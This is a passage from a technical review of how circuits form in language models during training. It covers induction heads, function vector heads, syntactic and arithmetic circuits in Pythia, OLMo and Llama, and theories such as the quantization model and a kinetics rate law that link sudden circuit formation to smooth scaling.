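Training data can change when an ability appears, even if model size stays the same. Baherwani and colleagues trained 160-million-parameter models on artificial sequences before ordinary text. These models tended to learn to complete a repeated word earlier, even counting the extra training. They did not consistently learn to continue a numbered list earlier, and the experiment used only four seeds.

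### One ability, several circuits in turn

A network can also go through several mechanisms before it fully acquires an ability. In *Beyond Induction Heads*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) gave a small transformer four labelled items and asked it to label a fifth. Three tasks were possible, each with its own labels for the same items. The fifth item was not among the examples, so an induction head could not copy its label. The network had to infer the task from the examples.

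With one head per layer, accuracy rose in three steps, and the attention patterns changed at each.

| Accuracy | What the network used |
|---|---|
| 30 to 40% | Only the item to be labelled, with its possible labels stored in the parameters |
| About 75% | That item and the labels in the examples, but not which label belonged to which example |
| 100% | The complete examples, with each item joined to its label |

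A simpler version with two tasks shows why the labels alone are useful. Suppose that the label for "fox" is A in one task and B in the other, and that no two items share a label within a task. If another item in the examples has the label A, then "fox" can't be A in the current task, so the answer is B. With K items in total, the chance that the wrong label appears among the four examples is 4 / (K − 1). The network is then certain of the answer, and otherwise it guesses between two labels:

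accuracy = p + (1 − p) / 2, where p = 4 / (K − 1)

This gives 79% for 8 items and 56% for 32. Networks that the researchers restricted to this method matched the predictions almost exactly.

With two heads per layer, the steps in accuracy largely disappeared. One head relied on stored labels while another developed towards the complete solution, but at about step 30,000 the second head's attention pattern briefly resembled the one from the middle stage. Accuracy can therefore change smoothly even when the model is switching between circuits.

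Minegishi and colleagues looked for similar patterns in GPT2-XL, a 48-layer language model, while it classified film reviews. Its early layers linked reviews to their labels more strongly, and later layers attended more to the labels, in the same order as in the small network's final circuit. But they examined the model only after training and did not intervene on it, so they can't say when these patterns formed or whether the model's classifications depended on them.

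### Finding a circuit without displacing memorisation

The delays described here have a different cause from the one in the circuit-efficiency theory, where a network fits its training data by memorising and later switches to a circuit that needs less parameter norm. Baherwani and colleagues call these delays abrupt learning. They distinguish them from grokking, where the training loss is already low, because here it stays high until the network finds the solution.

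Gopalani and Hu trained their network on new examples at every step, so it had no fixed set of answers to memorise. They also used no weight decay, so no penalty favoured a more efficient circuit. The network still learned suddenly. Baherwani and colleagues' patching experiment gives similar evidence from language models. Supplying the missing attention patterns was enough to improve the Pythia models' accuracy, without removing any memorised answers. In Nanda and colleagues' modular addition network, by contrast, removing the memorised part of the output improved accuracy before the network grokked.

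In Minegishi and colleagues' network, the first circuit to form relied on stored labels. Circuits that used the examples later replaced it, but they had a much lower training loss, since the first circuit was wrong about two-thirds of the time. Efficiency matters most when both circuits already fit the training data, and here the first one did not.

Repetition in the training data can help or hinder learning. In experiments by Zucchet and colleagues, showing one vector more often helped the network learn where to attend, and it then learned to handle the other vectors sooner. Hernandez and colleagues found that language models became worse at copying, and their induction heads weakened, when part of the training text was repeated too often. Repeated text may therefore help a model find an attention pattern but still interfere with the circuit that uses it.

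## Language model circuits that form gradually or resist counting

The patching experiment on Pythia compares a model just before and just after it acquires an ability. That design suits a circuit that appears at one moment and then stays the same. Other researchers have followed circuits through the rest of training and across model sizes, and found that the components behind an ability often change while the ability stays steady.

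### Similar algorithms in changing components

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) tracked the circuits for four simple tasks in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Their checkpoints spanned all 300 billion tokens of training.

| Task | Example prompt | Right continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" | Mary |
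| Pronoun | "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" | he |
| Later year | "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" | Any number above 32 |
| Verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" | are |

Their method estimates how much each connection between attention heads and MLPs affects the answer, then looks for the smallest set of top-ranked connections that preserves at least 80% of the model's performance. To test a set, the researchers replace the signals on all other connections with signals from a prompt that calls for a different answer, such as one in which Mary gives the drink.

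Models of different sizes learned each task after about the same number of training tokens, and all but the smallest ended up performing about equally well. Larger models learned faster only up to a certain size. On the recipient task, models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned fastest, while those with 6.9 and 12 billion learned about as fast as the 160-million-parameter model. Baherwani and colleagues found that larger models learned earlier among models of up to 410 million parameters, but these results suggest that the trend may not continue in bigger ones.

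In models of every size that learned the recipient task, the heads that copy the right name to the end of the sentence appeared between about 2 and 8 billion training tokens, during or just before the improvement in performance. This supports the idea that new mechanisms cause jumps during training, but it doesn't help explain jumps across scale, because models of very different sizes formed the same mechanism at about the same time.

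Individual heads changed function during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head began copying names after 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at 30 billion. The main head for continuing sequences, which helps with the later-year task, lost that function near the end of training just as another head became better at it. Performance stayed steady throughout.

To find out whether the algorithm had changed along with the heads, Tigges and colleagues worked out how the fully trained model does the recipient task. Early heads detect that "John" has occurred twice. Other heads use this information to steer attention away from "John". The last group copies "Mary" or lowers the logit of "John". For each step, the researchers compared the damage from disabling the identified heads with the damage from disabling every component that could have had the same effect. The identified heads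 generally accounted for more than half the damage, and for over 70% in the last step. These shares stayed stable from when the circuit formed until the end of training, in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

The circuits differed between models. The 160-million-parameter model lacked one type of head that the larger models used to detect the repeated name. Larger models also tended to have more components in their circuits. The correlation between model size and circuit size ranged from 0.6 to 0.9 depending on the task, but these figures come from only about half a dozen model sizes. Tigges and colleagues also warn that harder tasks, which small models can't do, may allow a greater variety of algorithms.

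### Change after the ability has settled

The circuit for verb agreement can change a lot without any visible effect on performance. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) studied sentences like "The key to the cabinet is", where another noun comes between the subject and the verb. They used Pythia's 1-billion-parameter model and ten training runs of the 410-million-parameter version. After 512 of the 143,000 training steps, no model could make the verb agree with the subject. By step 2,000, the ten smaller models had a median accuracy of 96.9%.

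The researchers measured how strongly a model prefers the right verb by the agreement gap G, which for a singular subject is

G = log (probability of "is" / probability of "are")

They then replaced the output of a group of components with its average over many sentences to test whether the model needs those components. In a second test, they replaced the output with what the same components produce for the matching plural sentence, to see whether the components control the verb.

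necessity = (G − G after averaging) / G

sufficiency = (G − G after swapping) / (G − G for the plural sentence)

In the finished 1-billion-parameter model, G was 3.48 for the original sentences and −3.48 for their counterparts. Averaging the output of 18 neurons and one attention head reduced G to 0.76, a necessity of 78%. Swapping that output reduced G to −2.29, a sufficiency of 83%. The 18 neurons are about one in 6,000 of those in the part of the model that the researchers tested.

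Yao and colleagues estimated, at different points in training, how many neurons at the subject's position it took to reach 50% on both measures. The number generally kept falling long after accuracy had stopped improving, and levelled off halfway through training. But it did not fall steadily. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the estimate was 42 neurons at step 8,000, 21 at step 18,000 and 41 at step 50,000. All 21 neurons at step 18,000 were among the earlier 42, and 20 of them were among the later 41, so the model had a fairly stable core of neurons and a changing number of others.

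The attention heads changed too. At first, two heads in the last layer of the 1-billion-parameter model carried information about the subject to the verb. By step 18,000, a head two layers earlier had become the most important, and many of the neurons had begun to work through it instead. In every model, the set of three most important heads changed between step 2,000 and the end of training.

Yao and colleagues compare this process to grokking, but the resemblance is only partial. The early, diffuse circuit already did well on sentences the researchers had generated for the test, so there was no late rise in accuracy, and they found no sign that the model had been relying on memorized examples.

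Some induction heads do not last, even though their formation is the clearest example of a sudden change in language models. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, looked for induction heads in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, which uses about 1 billion of its parameters for each token. Xu counted a head if, on sequences of random tokens, it gave the right position at least 50 times as much attention as a typical other position. All three models had at least three such heads within about the first 2% of training.

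Of the heads that passed this test either when the circuit first formed or at the end, only about a third passed both times. In OLMo the overlap was low because new heads joined the circuit, while in the other two models some of the strongest early heads also lost the pattern. The final circuits had only three or four heads, so a single head can change the overlap a lot, but the overlap stayed between 0.2 and 0.5 when Xu varied the cut-off from 30 to 100.

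Xu then removed the heads that had lost the pattern. In Pythia, removing them lowered accuracy on repeated random tokens by 10.2 percentage points when the circuit had just formed, but had no effect at the end of training. In OLMoE, one head's attention to the right position fell from 156 times the typical level to no more than average, but removing it at the end of training still lowered accuracy by 3.1 points. This head had switched to finding the previous occurrence of the current token, which is another step in completing a repeated sequence, so it was still part of the circuit even though it no longer counted as an induction head. These final measurements are noisy because the models got only 4 to 5% of the test items right, and Xu had only one training run of each model.

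In the most abrupt change Xu found, the share of heads in OLMo that attend mainly to the first token of the text, whatever it is, rose from 7% to 70% between two checkpoints, at 117 and 264 billion tokens. This change was unrelated to induction, and Xu does not connect it with any new ability. A sudden change in attention therefore does not by itself show that a model has gained a new ability.

More and more attention heads became involved in factual recall during training. *Time Course MechInterp* (Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) tested OLMo-7B on 160 facts, with prompts such as "Canada has the capital city of", at 40 checkpoints between 20 and 838 billion training tokens and in the final model. Accuracy first reached 80% after 104 billion tokens for facts about places and after 293 billion for the names of authors, directors and chief executives.

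The researchers traced the main routes by which information reached the output for each token. They called a head active if it appeared in more than a tenth of these routes, averaged over all the facts or over a narrower group such as the answers to one type of question. The number of active heads grew from 113 to 423 out of 1,024. From one checkpoint to the next, 95% of the heads that were active for all kinds of tokens kept their role, compared with 48% of those active only for particular answers.

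Some of this turnover could come from the cut-off, since a tiny change in the model can move a head that appears in about 10% of routes into a different category. Hakimi and colleagues report that other reasonable cut-offs gave the same overall trends. But they did not intervene on the heads, so a head that counts as active may have little effect on the answer. Their results are better evidence that many heads gradually become active than that all of them are necessary.

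### Arithmetic as a collection of rules of thumb

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found no single general procedure for arithmetic in the four language models they examined, the largest of which was Llama 3 70B. Arithmetic should have been a favourable case for the circuit explanation, because addition has a known general procedure that a circuit could carry out.

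Researchers used prompts like "226 − 68 =", with numbers small enough for the model to treat each one as a single token. Patching showed that a few attention heads bring the numbers and the operator to the final position, where MLPs in the middle and later layers produce the answer. When the researchers replaced the output of everything outside this circuit with its average, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 kept 96% of its performance. About 200 neurons in each of the later layers, or 1.5% of the layer's neurons, accounted for most of the circuit's performance.

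Many of these neurons follow simple rules. One is active when the answer to a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of all the numbers in that range. Nikankin and colleagues sorted the rules into types and found that 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation fitted at least one type. The model gets its answer by adding up the effects of many such neurons, a method the researchers call a bag of heuristics.

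Rough rules can give an exact answer if there are enough of them. Suppose a model has only three rules that apply to 226 − 68.

| Rule added | Answers that fit all the rules so far |
|---|---|
| The answer is between 150 and 180 | 31 numbers |
| The answer ends in 8 | 158, 168 and 178 |
| The answer is between 140 and 165 | 158 |

With the first rule, the model has a 1 in 31 chance of guessing right. With two rules the chance is 1 in 3, and with all three the model is certain to be right. Performance on this subtraction improves sharply when the model learns the last rule. But other subtractions depend on other rules, so the average over many of them can rise gradually as the model learns more rules. This would fit the smooth improvement that Schaeffer and colleagues found when they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic.

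Nikankin and colleagues also found that rules appeared throughout training, and that the set gradually came to resemble the one in the finished model. Even early in training, the rules explained most of what the model got right, so they saw no earlier mechanism that the rules had displaced. This is hard to describe as competition between memorising and generalising circuits. A rule about answers between 150 and 180 covers many subtractions without storing any one of them, but it isn't a method of subtracting.

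The study is a limited test of emergence because the researchers tracked the rules through training but did not examine why larger models do better at arithmetic. They also analysed only prompts that the models answered correctly. The answers to GPT-3's longer sums can take several tokens, and a model might use a more orderly procedure when it has to produce an answer digit by digit.

There is also evidence that language models add in a more structured way. Zhou and colleagues (2024) proposed that pretrained models use Fourier features, which are waves like those in the modular addition circuit. Nikankin and colleagues accept that the waves matter but consider them part of a more complicated mechanism. They point out that Zhou and colleagues studied models finetuned on arithmetic, and this extra training may have made the method more regular than it is in an ordinary model.

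The two descriptions may partly apply to the same neurons. A wave that repeats every ten numbers has the same value at 158, 168 and 178, so a neuron that follows it will seem to apply a rule about the last digit. A wave with a very long period changes little between neighbouring numbers, so a neuron that follows it will seem to apply a rule about a range. Researchers could test which description fits better by removing one element and checking which sums the model gets wrong more often. Removing a rule about a range should affect only answers in or near that range, while a wave contributes to every sum.

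### Which heads support few-shot learning

Few-shot learning means doing a task from a handful of examples in the prompt, as GPT-3 did in its arithmetic tests. It may explain many other emergent abilities. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) cites an argument that these abilities result from a predictable improvement in learning from examples, combined with training to follow instructions. Induction heads have been the leading candidate for the mechanism of few-shot learning, but some of the evidence for them concerned a different ability.

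*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) describes an alternative to induction heads, namely attention heads whose output represents the task itself, such as turning a singular noun into a plural. Some of these function vector heads do not behave like induction heads on repeated random tokens. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared function vector heads with induction heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

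1. They gave the model prompts with ten correct examples of a task and averaged each head's output.
2. They shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer demonstrated the task.
3. They inserted the average output of one head into the run on the shuffled prompt, and measured how much the model's score for the right answer rose.

They then disabled the highest-scoring heads of each type and tested the models on 19 tasks that they had not used to choose the function vector heads. Baherwani and colleagues' patching experiment lacked this safeguard.

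In Yin and Steinhardt's first experiment, removing induction heads did more harm than removing random heads, but less than removing function vector heads. The two types overlap, though: function vector heads typically have higher induction scores than 90 to 95% of all heads. Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated the experiment without removing any head that ranked in the top 2% for the other type. In models with more than 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads then did little more harm than removing random heads, while removing function vector heads still did serious damage.

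Olsson and colleagues had instead measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. On that measure, induction heads mattered more than function vector heads in most of the larger models. Both findings can be right, but the evidence from this measure does not show that induction heads drive few-shot learning in large models. Explaining an emergent few-shot ability by the formation of induction heads therefore requires separate evidence.

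In the 70-million-parameter model, the two types of head contributed about equally to few-shot learning, but the advantage of function vector heads grew with model size. Larger models may therefore depend on a different mechanism for the same ability, although the shift in importance is gradual.

The shift during training is also gradual. Many function vector heads began as induction heads, and Yin and Steinhardt saw none change in the opposite direction. They speculate that the simpler mechanism helps the model learn the more complex one. In one of these heads, the induction pattern weakened as the function vector behaviour developed, so there is no obvious moment when one circuit replaced the other.

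### When is it one circuit?

All these studies use a cut-off to decide what belongs to a circuit. Tigges and colleagues required 80% of the model's performance, Yao and colleagues required 50% necessity and sufficiency, and Xu required 50 times the typical attention. The cut-off affects the circuit's size and can affect when it seems to have formed.

Suppose four heads together raise the logit of the right answer by 10, and their contributions add up. Head A contributes 4 and forms at step 1,000. Head B contributes 3.5 and forms at step 2,000, head C contributes 1.5 and forms at step 5,000, and head D contributes 1 and forms at step 20,000.

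| Share of the logit required | Smallest circuit | Step at which it is complete |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | A and B | 2,000 |
| 80% | A, B and C | 5,000 |
| 80% | A, B and D | 20,000 |
| 95% | A, B, C and D | 20,000 |

The circuit has two, three or four heads, depending on the cut-off. At an 80% cut-off, two circuits of the same size meet it, and they are complete at very different times. A method that always takes the largest contributions first would find only one of them, but only because of that selection rule.

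The ambiguity extends beyond the list of components to the algorithm itself. According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a mechanistic explanation has to state which algorithm a network uses and where in the network it is. The paper calls an explanation identifiable if only one algorithm meets the chosen validity criteria, and it reports experiments in which explanations failed this test at every stage of the explanation process. If several algorithms in several places explain a behaviour equally well, the claim that one new circuit appeared has no definite meaning without a criterion for what counts as the same circuit.

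A natural solution is to count algorithms and ignore which components carry them out. By that standard, the Pythia models kept one circuit for the recipient task even as their attention heads changed. But this works only if researchers agree on the algorithm, which can be hard, as the dispute over waves and rules of thumb in arithmetic shows.

### What causal tests can establish without a boundary

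A defender of the circuit explanation can reply that a mechanism doesn't need a sharp boundary to be real. Yao and colleagues say that their 18 neurons and one head are not the complete mechanism for verb agreement. Another head and some neurons at the preposition also carry information about the subject, and the researchers made several choices by hand. Yet changing the group's output controls the verb, even in types of sentences that weren't used to find the group. On sentences adapted from Wikipedia, the group had a necessity of 73% and a sufficiency of 82%.

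This reply works for claims about what a group of components does. If swapping the components' output reverses the model's preference from "is" to "are" in many kinds of sentence, they carry information about whether the subject is singular or plural, and adding a few more neurons to the list would not change that conclusion. Similarly, the attention patterns that Baherwani and colleagues transplanted between Pythia checkpoints affect the answer whether or not 16 heads is the right number.

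The reply is weaker for claims about how many circuits there are or when one formed. The cut-off matters more when the components develop slowly. If all four heads in the example had formed between steps 1,000 and 2,000, every cut-off would date the circuit to that interval. When heads form over 19,000 steps, the date depends largely on which cut-off researchers choose. Instead of deciding exactly when the circuit became complete, researchers can measure the combined causal effect of its components at every checkpoint. A steep rise in that effect would be evidence of a sudden change in mechanism.

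Causal tests can also give the wrong answer when mechanisms overlap. In Yin and Steinhardt's first experiment, removing induction heads harmed few-shot learning, and only their second experiment showed that most of the harm came from heads that did both jobs. Two rival explanations may also pass the same test if they predict the same effect from the intervention. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* refers to a framework that would require an explanation to meet several complementary criteria. Yao and colleagues come closer to this than most, since they tested their components in two ways and on several types of sentence.

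### Emergence without a jump

Krakauer and colleagues object to the idea that emergence is about sudden changes at all. In the study of complex systems, they argue, a property is emergent when a system reorganises so that a much simpler description can predict its behaviour. Engineers can describe flowing water by its pressure and total mass without tracking each molecule. Such a description need not become available abruptly. They list five conditions, of which at least some should hold:

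- a new internal organisation arises as the number of components grows;
- the system changes rapidly, as in a phase transition, into a form that calls for a new description;
- the system makes use of compressed internal representations;
- it finds a small set of basic elements from which it can build up the rest;
- what it learned on one task works on others.

A rapid change is one item on this list, but it counts only if it brings a new organisation. Krakauer and colleagues give the example of a computer program that works only once a programmer adds its last loop. Its performance then jumps, but nothing has emerged. They also reject double descent as evidence of emergence, because simple linear regression shows it too.

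Test scores therefore can't establish emergence in language models without evidence from inside the network. Krakauer and colleagues treat Othello-GPT, a transformer trained on legal moves in the board game Othello, as a possible case of emergence because it formed an internal representation of the board. But they note that this representation may be a large bag of heuristics, and that there is only weak evidence that the model uses it to choose moves. They consider the evidence for emergence in language models suggestive but incomplete.

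By their standard, the wave circuit for modular addition is a good candidate for emergence even though it grew gradually, because a few frequencies describe what hundreds of neurons do. The recipient task in Pythia also has a simple description, which stays accurate even as the individual heads doing the task change. Arithmetic is a weaker case if Nikankin and colleagues are right, because a full account of the model's method would need to list many separate rules.

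The dispute is partly about words. Wei and colleagues defined emergence by whether smaller models' scores predict the abilities of larger ones, and that remains a reasonable question even if physicists use the term differently. We can't answer it with a simple description of the finished mechanism, because the algorithm for the recipient task is much the same at 160 million and 2.8 billion parameters. Knowing that algorithm would not have helped anyone predict which tasks only the larger model can do.

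## Theories that link many circuits to smooth scaling

Even a complete description of a circuit doesn't show how large a model must be, or how long it must train, before the circuit forms. Researchers have tried to predict this with several mathematical theories, based on how often a skill is useful, how many parts its circuit has, or what the training text contains. If models acquire abilities suddenly, these theories must also explain why their overall loss falls so smoothly.

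### Skills that come in discrete units

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) propose that a model's learning comes in indivisible units, called quanta, that each retrieve a fact, carry out an algorithm or provide some other basic skill. They make three assumptions about these quanta.

1. A model either has a unit or lacks it, and its loss depends only on which units it has.
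2. Some units are useful more often than others, and models learn the most useful ones first. A larger model has the same units as a smaller one, plus some further down the list.
3. The frequencies follow a power law. The k-th unit helps to predict a share p(k) of the text, and p(k) is proportional to k^−(α+1), where α is a positive constant.

Suppose each piece of text depends on one unit, and the average loss on that text is b before the model learns the unit and a afterwards. A model with the first n units then has an average loss of

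L(n) = a + (b − a) × [p(n+1) + p(n+2) + …]

The sum in brackets is the share of the text whose unit is still missing. For large n, an integral gives a good approximation to it:

∫ k^−(α+1) dk from n to infinity = n^−α / α

The reducible loss, L(n) − a, is therefore proportional to n^−α. If α is 0.5, doubling the number of units reduces this loss to 2^−0.5, or about 71%, of its previous value.

| Units learned | Share of text that depends on the latest unit | Reducible loss left |
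|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.038% | 7.6% |
| 200 | 0.014% | 5.4% |
| 400 | 0.005% | 3.8% |
| 800 | 0.002% | 2.7% |

When the model learns the 100th unit, it removes all the reducible loss on the tokens that depend on that unit. Only about one token in 2,600 does, so the average loss barely changes, and thousands of these sudden improvements can add up to a smooth curve.

Michaud and colleagues assume that every unit takes up the same number of parameters, C. A model with N parameters then has room for N/C units, its reducible loss falls as N^−α, and the k-th unit appears when the model reaches C × k parameters. For data, they assume that a model needs a fixed number of relevant examples, τ, to learn a unit. The k-th unit then appears once the number of training examples, D, reaches τ / p(k), and the reducible loss falls as D^(−α/(α+1)). If α is 0.5, a unit that is useful half as often needs twice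 as much data but a model only 1.6 times as large.

In principle, this makes emergent abilities predictable. Researchers would estimate how often a skill helps predict the training text, then use that to estimate the scale at which the skill should appear. A test score would jump if the test depended on one unit, or on several close together in the list, and would rise gradually if it depended on units spread across the list. Michaud and colleagues suggest such forecasts but do not make one for a language model.

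### Evidence from parity tasks and Pythia

The researchers first built a task that meets their assumptions. It combines 500 versions of the sparse parity problem, each with its own three relevant bits out of 100, and a marker in the input shows which version applies. The versions appear with power-law frequencies (α = 0.4). As network size, training data or training time increased, the average loss fell roughly as a power law, while the loss on each version dropped suddenly. The networks learned the versions roughly in order of frequency.

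Some results differed from the theory's predictions. A version that appeared half as often took about 1.75 times as long to learn, rather than twice as long. The loss therefore fell faster during training than expected, with an exponent of about 0.45 instead of 0.29. The exponent for network size also differed from α, and Michaud and colleagues suspect that size affects how well a network learns as well as how much it can hold. The experiment shows that the mechanism can work in a task designed to have separate units, but it doesn't show whether language has such units.

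For language, they measured the loss of seven Pythia models on about 10 million tokens. The average loss of the six smallest models followed a power law with an exponent of 0.083. They left out the largest model because its loss did not fit the curve. At that exponent, halving the reducible loss would take about 4,200 times as many units.

On some tokens, the loss dropped suddenly at one model size, as expected if the prediction depends on a single unit. On most tokens, it fell gradually over several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that these predictions depend on many units, each of which helps a little. The theory is hard to refute because it can attribute any sudden drop to one unit and any gradual fall to many. Michaud and colleagues had only one training run at each size, so they acknowledge that some of the sudden drops could be noise.

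Finally, they looked for the units themselves. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well and grouped tokens that would change the model's parameters in similar ways during training. Many of the groups had a recognizable theme, such as continuing a sequence of numbers. If each group corresponds to a unit, the group sizes should fall with rank as a power law with an exponent of −1.08. The measured exponent was −1.24.

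Michaud and colleagues consider this compatible with the theory because they put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. But agreement is easy to reach with a margin that wide. An exponent of −1.24 would mean that each doubling of the number of units leaves 85% of the reducible loss, compared with the 94% implied by the models' actual losses. When the researchers tried the method on the parity task, where the true exponent was −1.4, it gave about −1.1. They also left out tokens that the model could predict by copying earlier text, because early experiments suggested that the method grouped these badly, so the evidence doesn't cover the work of induction heads. Since all the groups come from one finished model, it's impossible to tell from them when any unit appeared.

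### The same curve without sudden learning

The smooth fall in average loss is weak evidence for discrete units, because gradual learning can produce the same curve. Suppose that each skill improves continuously, so that after D examples the loss on text that needs the k-th skill has shrunk to a fraction e^(−D × p(k) / τ) of its original value. Adding up all the skills gives a reducible loss proportional to

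D^(−α/(α+1))

This version gives the same exponent as before, although every skill is learned gradually. The two versions differ only in the loss curves for individual skills. When D reaches τ / p(k), a discrete skill appears all at once, while a gradual one still has 37% of its original loss.

Other theories do not assume separate skills. Michaud and colleagues cite one that derives the power law from the number of dimensions along which the data vary, and another that divides a model's error into mathematical components instead of skills. They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete, and they accept that a smooth process might more simply explain gradual improvement in language models.

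*Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives a power-law distribution of subtasks from more basic assumptions about the data, which supports Michaud and colleagues' third assumption. Unlike in their theory, networks in this model learn the subtasks gradually and in parallel instead of one after another. Overall performance could then scale smoothly across many separate skills even if few of those skills appeared suddenly.

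### Why a circuit with several parts forms abruptly

A single skill can also appear suddenly without being indivisible. Take a circuit with two parts, whose strengths are u and v. The circuit's output is u × v, the right output is 1, and the loss is ½(1 − uv)². Gradient descent changes the two parts at these speeds:

speed of u = v × (1 − uv)

speed of v = u × (1 − uv)

How fast each part grows depends on the strength of the other. While v is close to zero, a stronger u hardly improves the output, so training strengthens u only slowly. The table compares a circuit whose two parts both start at 0.01 with a one-part circuit that starts with the same output.

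| Time | Output of the two-part circuit | Loss left, two parts | Loss left, one part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 0.0007 | 99.9% | 13.5% |
| 2 | 0.005 | 98.9% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 0.04 | 92% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 0.23 | 59% | under 0.1% |
| 5 | 0.69 | 10% | under 0.1% |
| 6 | 0.94 | 0.3% | under 0.1% |

The one-part circuit improves fastest at the beginning. The two-part circuit stays on a plateau while both parts grow, then improves rapidly, so its output follows an S-shaped curve. It reaches half the right output at about time 4.6. A three-part circuit whose parts also start at 0.01 reaches that point at about time 99, because each part's growth now depends on two other parts that also start small.

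An attention head has several such parts because it must form the right queries and keys, read the right information, and write it in a form that later layers can use. An induction circuit needs two heads. Zucchet and colleagues' equations for attention have the same structure as this example.

This account predicts the shape of the curve better than its timing. The length of the plateau depends on the number of parts and their starting strengths, which researchers rarely know before identifying the circuit. The plateau can shrink or disappear if many arrangements of the parts would work, because a random starting point is then more likely to be close to one of them. The strengths change continuously throughout, so an S-shaped curve is not evidence that the model gained an indivisible unit.

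### How training text delays an induction head

*Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* applies a similar analysis to whole circuits. It studies tasks in which a transformer must find relevant groups of tokens in its input, such as completing a pair of tokens that appeared earlier. The main theorem shows that if a model's weights start as a combination of a few simple operations, such as "attend to the previous position", they remain a combination of those operations throughout gradient descent. Researchers can then describe training with a few numbers instead of every parameter.

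For a transformer with two layers and one head in each, the number is 28. In experiments, most of the learning involved only four of the 28. Three make up an induction head, and the fourth is a memorised link from a token to the token it is usually paired with.

The memorised link has only one part, and the model learns it first. It then slows the formation of the induction head, because text that the model already predicts correctly provides almost no training signal. The signal for the induction head shrinks to a fraction

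r + (1 − r) × v

where r is the share of queries about rare tokens, whose partners the model can't memorise, and v is how often a common token appears with an unusual partner. If r is 10% and v is 20%, the induction head receives 28% of the signal it would otherwise get. With plain gradient descent, its remaining growth would take about 3.6 times as long. Repetition has the opposite effect. If the relevant pair appears three times in a long input instead of once, the signal is about three times as strong.

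This is competition between memorising and generalising, but circuit efficiency plays no part in it. The model learns the memorised link first because it is easier, and the induction head still forms eventually because predicting some of the text requires it.

The theory predicts which kinds of text will speed up or delay the formation of an induction head, but not the training step at which it will form. Earlier experiments had found that rare tokens, varying associations and repetition encourage in-context learning, so the theory explains a known pattern. In a more direct test, a network restricted to the four operations during training developed the abilities much as an unrestricted network did. The theory has no discrete units, since all four strengths vary continuously.

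A three-layer transformer with one head per layer can build an induction head from layers 1 and 2, 1 and 3, or 2 and 3. Small changes in two starting values could determine which of these three circuits formed. The starting strength of a circuit's own parts did not always predict whether it would form. The circuit in layers 1 and 3, for example, seemed to benefit when a part of the circuit in layers 1 and 2 started out stronger. Predicting which circuit forms will be even harder in a language model with hundreds of heads.

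The assumptions also limit where the theory applies. The proof treats common token pairs as interchangeable, gives rare tokens new representations in every sequence and holds fixed the weights that determine what each head passes on. It also uses the average training signal over all possible data, so it ignores the noise of ordinary training. It shows that weights that start in the right form keep it, but ordinary random weights don't start in that form. They moved towards it in the experiments, but the theory doesn't prove that they must. The analysis of timing covers a single two-layer design, so it doesn't explain why an ability would need a larger model.

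### A rate law for circuit formation

Dong (2026), in *The Kinetics of Training*, attempts to predict timing directly, by comparing the formation of a circuit to the formation of a crystal in a solution. The proposed law is

formation rate = sites × attempts × drive × e^(−β × K) − destruction

The sites are attention heads that have not yet specialized for another function, and the attempts are how often training produces new arrangements. The drive depends on how much of the training text requires the circuit. K is the number of missing parts, β is the penalty for each missing part, and destruction is the rate at which partly built circuits break down.

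The exponential comes from assuming that the last missing parts must all be right in the same attempt, with no benefit from getting only some of them right. If each part independently has a chance q of being right in a given attempt, the chance of getting all K right is q^K, which equals e^(−β × K) with β = −ln q. In a parity task, each additional missing part made the wait at least 11 times as long. For circuits in Pythia, Dong estimates β at about 0.23, so each additional part lengthens the wait by only about a quarter.

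This differs from the two-weight example, where both parts make hidden progress throughout the plateau. Hidden progress should take about the same time in every run, whereas the wait for a lucky coincidence should vary widely. Dong trained small transformers with 60 random seeds at each of several difficulty levels and found both patterns. Waiting times differed by only about 7% on easy tasks, but on the hardest they varied almost as much as they would by pure chance. A single training curve can't distinguish the two explanations, because both predict a plateau followed by a rapid rise.

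The comparison with crystals also assumes that training explores the available parameter settings thoroughly while the circuit is missing, so that the chance of forming the circuit at any moment doesn't depend on how long training has already run without it. Dong calls this the theory's one unproved premise. The waiting times on hard tasks are consistent with it but do not prove it.

Unlike the other theories, this one has passed a test specified in advance. In five Pythia models, the induction head formed at about 1.24 times the step at which the previous-token head had formed. Dong then used that ratio, unchanged, to predict when the induction head would form in six other Pythia models. For example, if the previous-token head formed at step 650, the induction head should form at about step 807. All six predictions were within 25% of the measured step, with a median error of 5%. The ratio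 was almost the same in OLMo-1B, which is from a different model family. These results are compatible with Baherwani and colleagues' finding that timing varies between seeds, because each prediction starts from the step at which the previous-token head formed.

The test supports the forecast more than the theory behind it. Five of the six models were versions of Pythia trained on text with duplicates removed, so similar timing is not surprising. Dong's figures imply that induction heads form at around step 800 in the larger models, but Pythia's nearest checkpoints are at steps 512 and 1,000, so the dates of both heads depend on estimates between checkpoints. Any theory in which one part forms soon after another could produce a nearly constant ratio, even if both parts grow gradually. Dong's direct measurements cover circuits with two to four parts, and over that range a straight line fits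 the waiting times as well as an exponential does.

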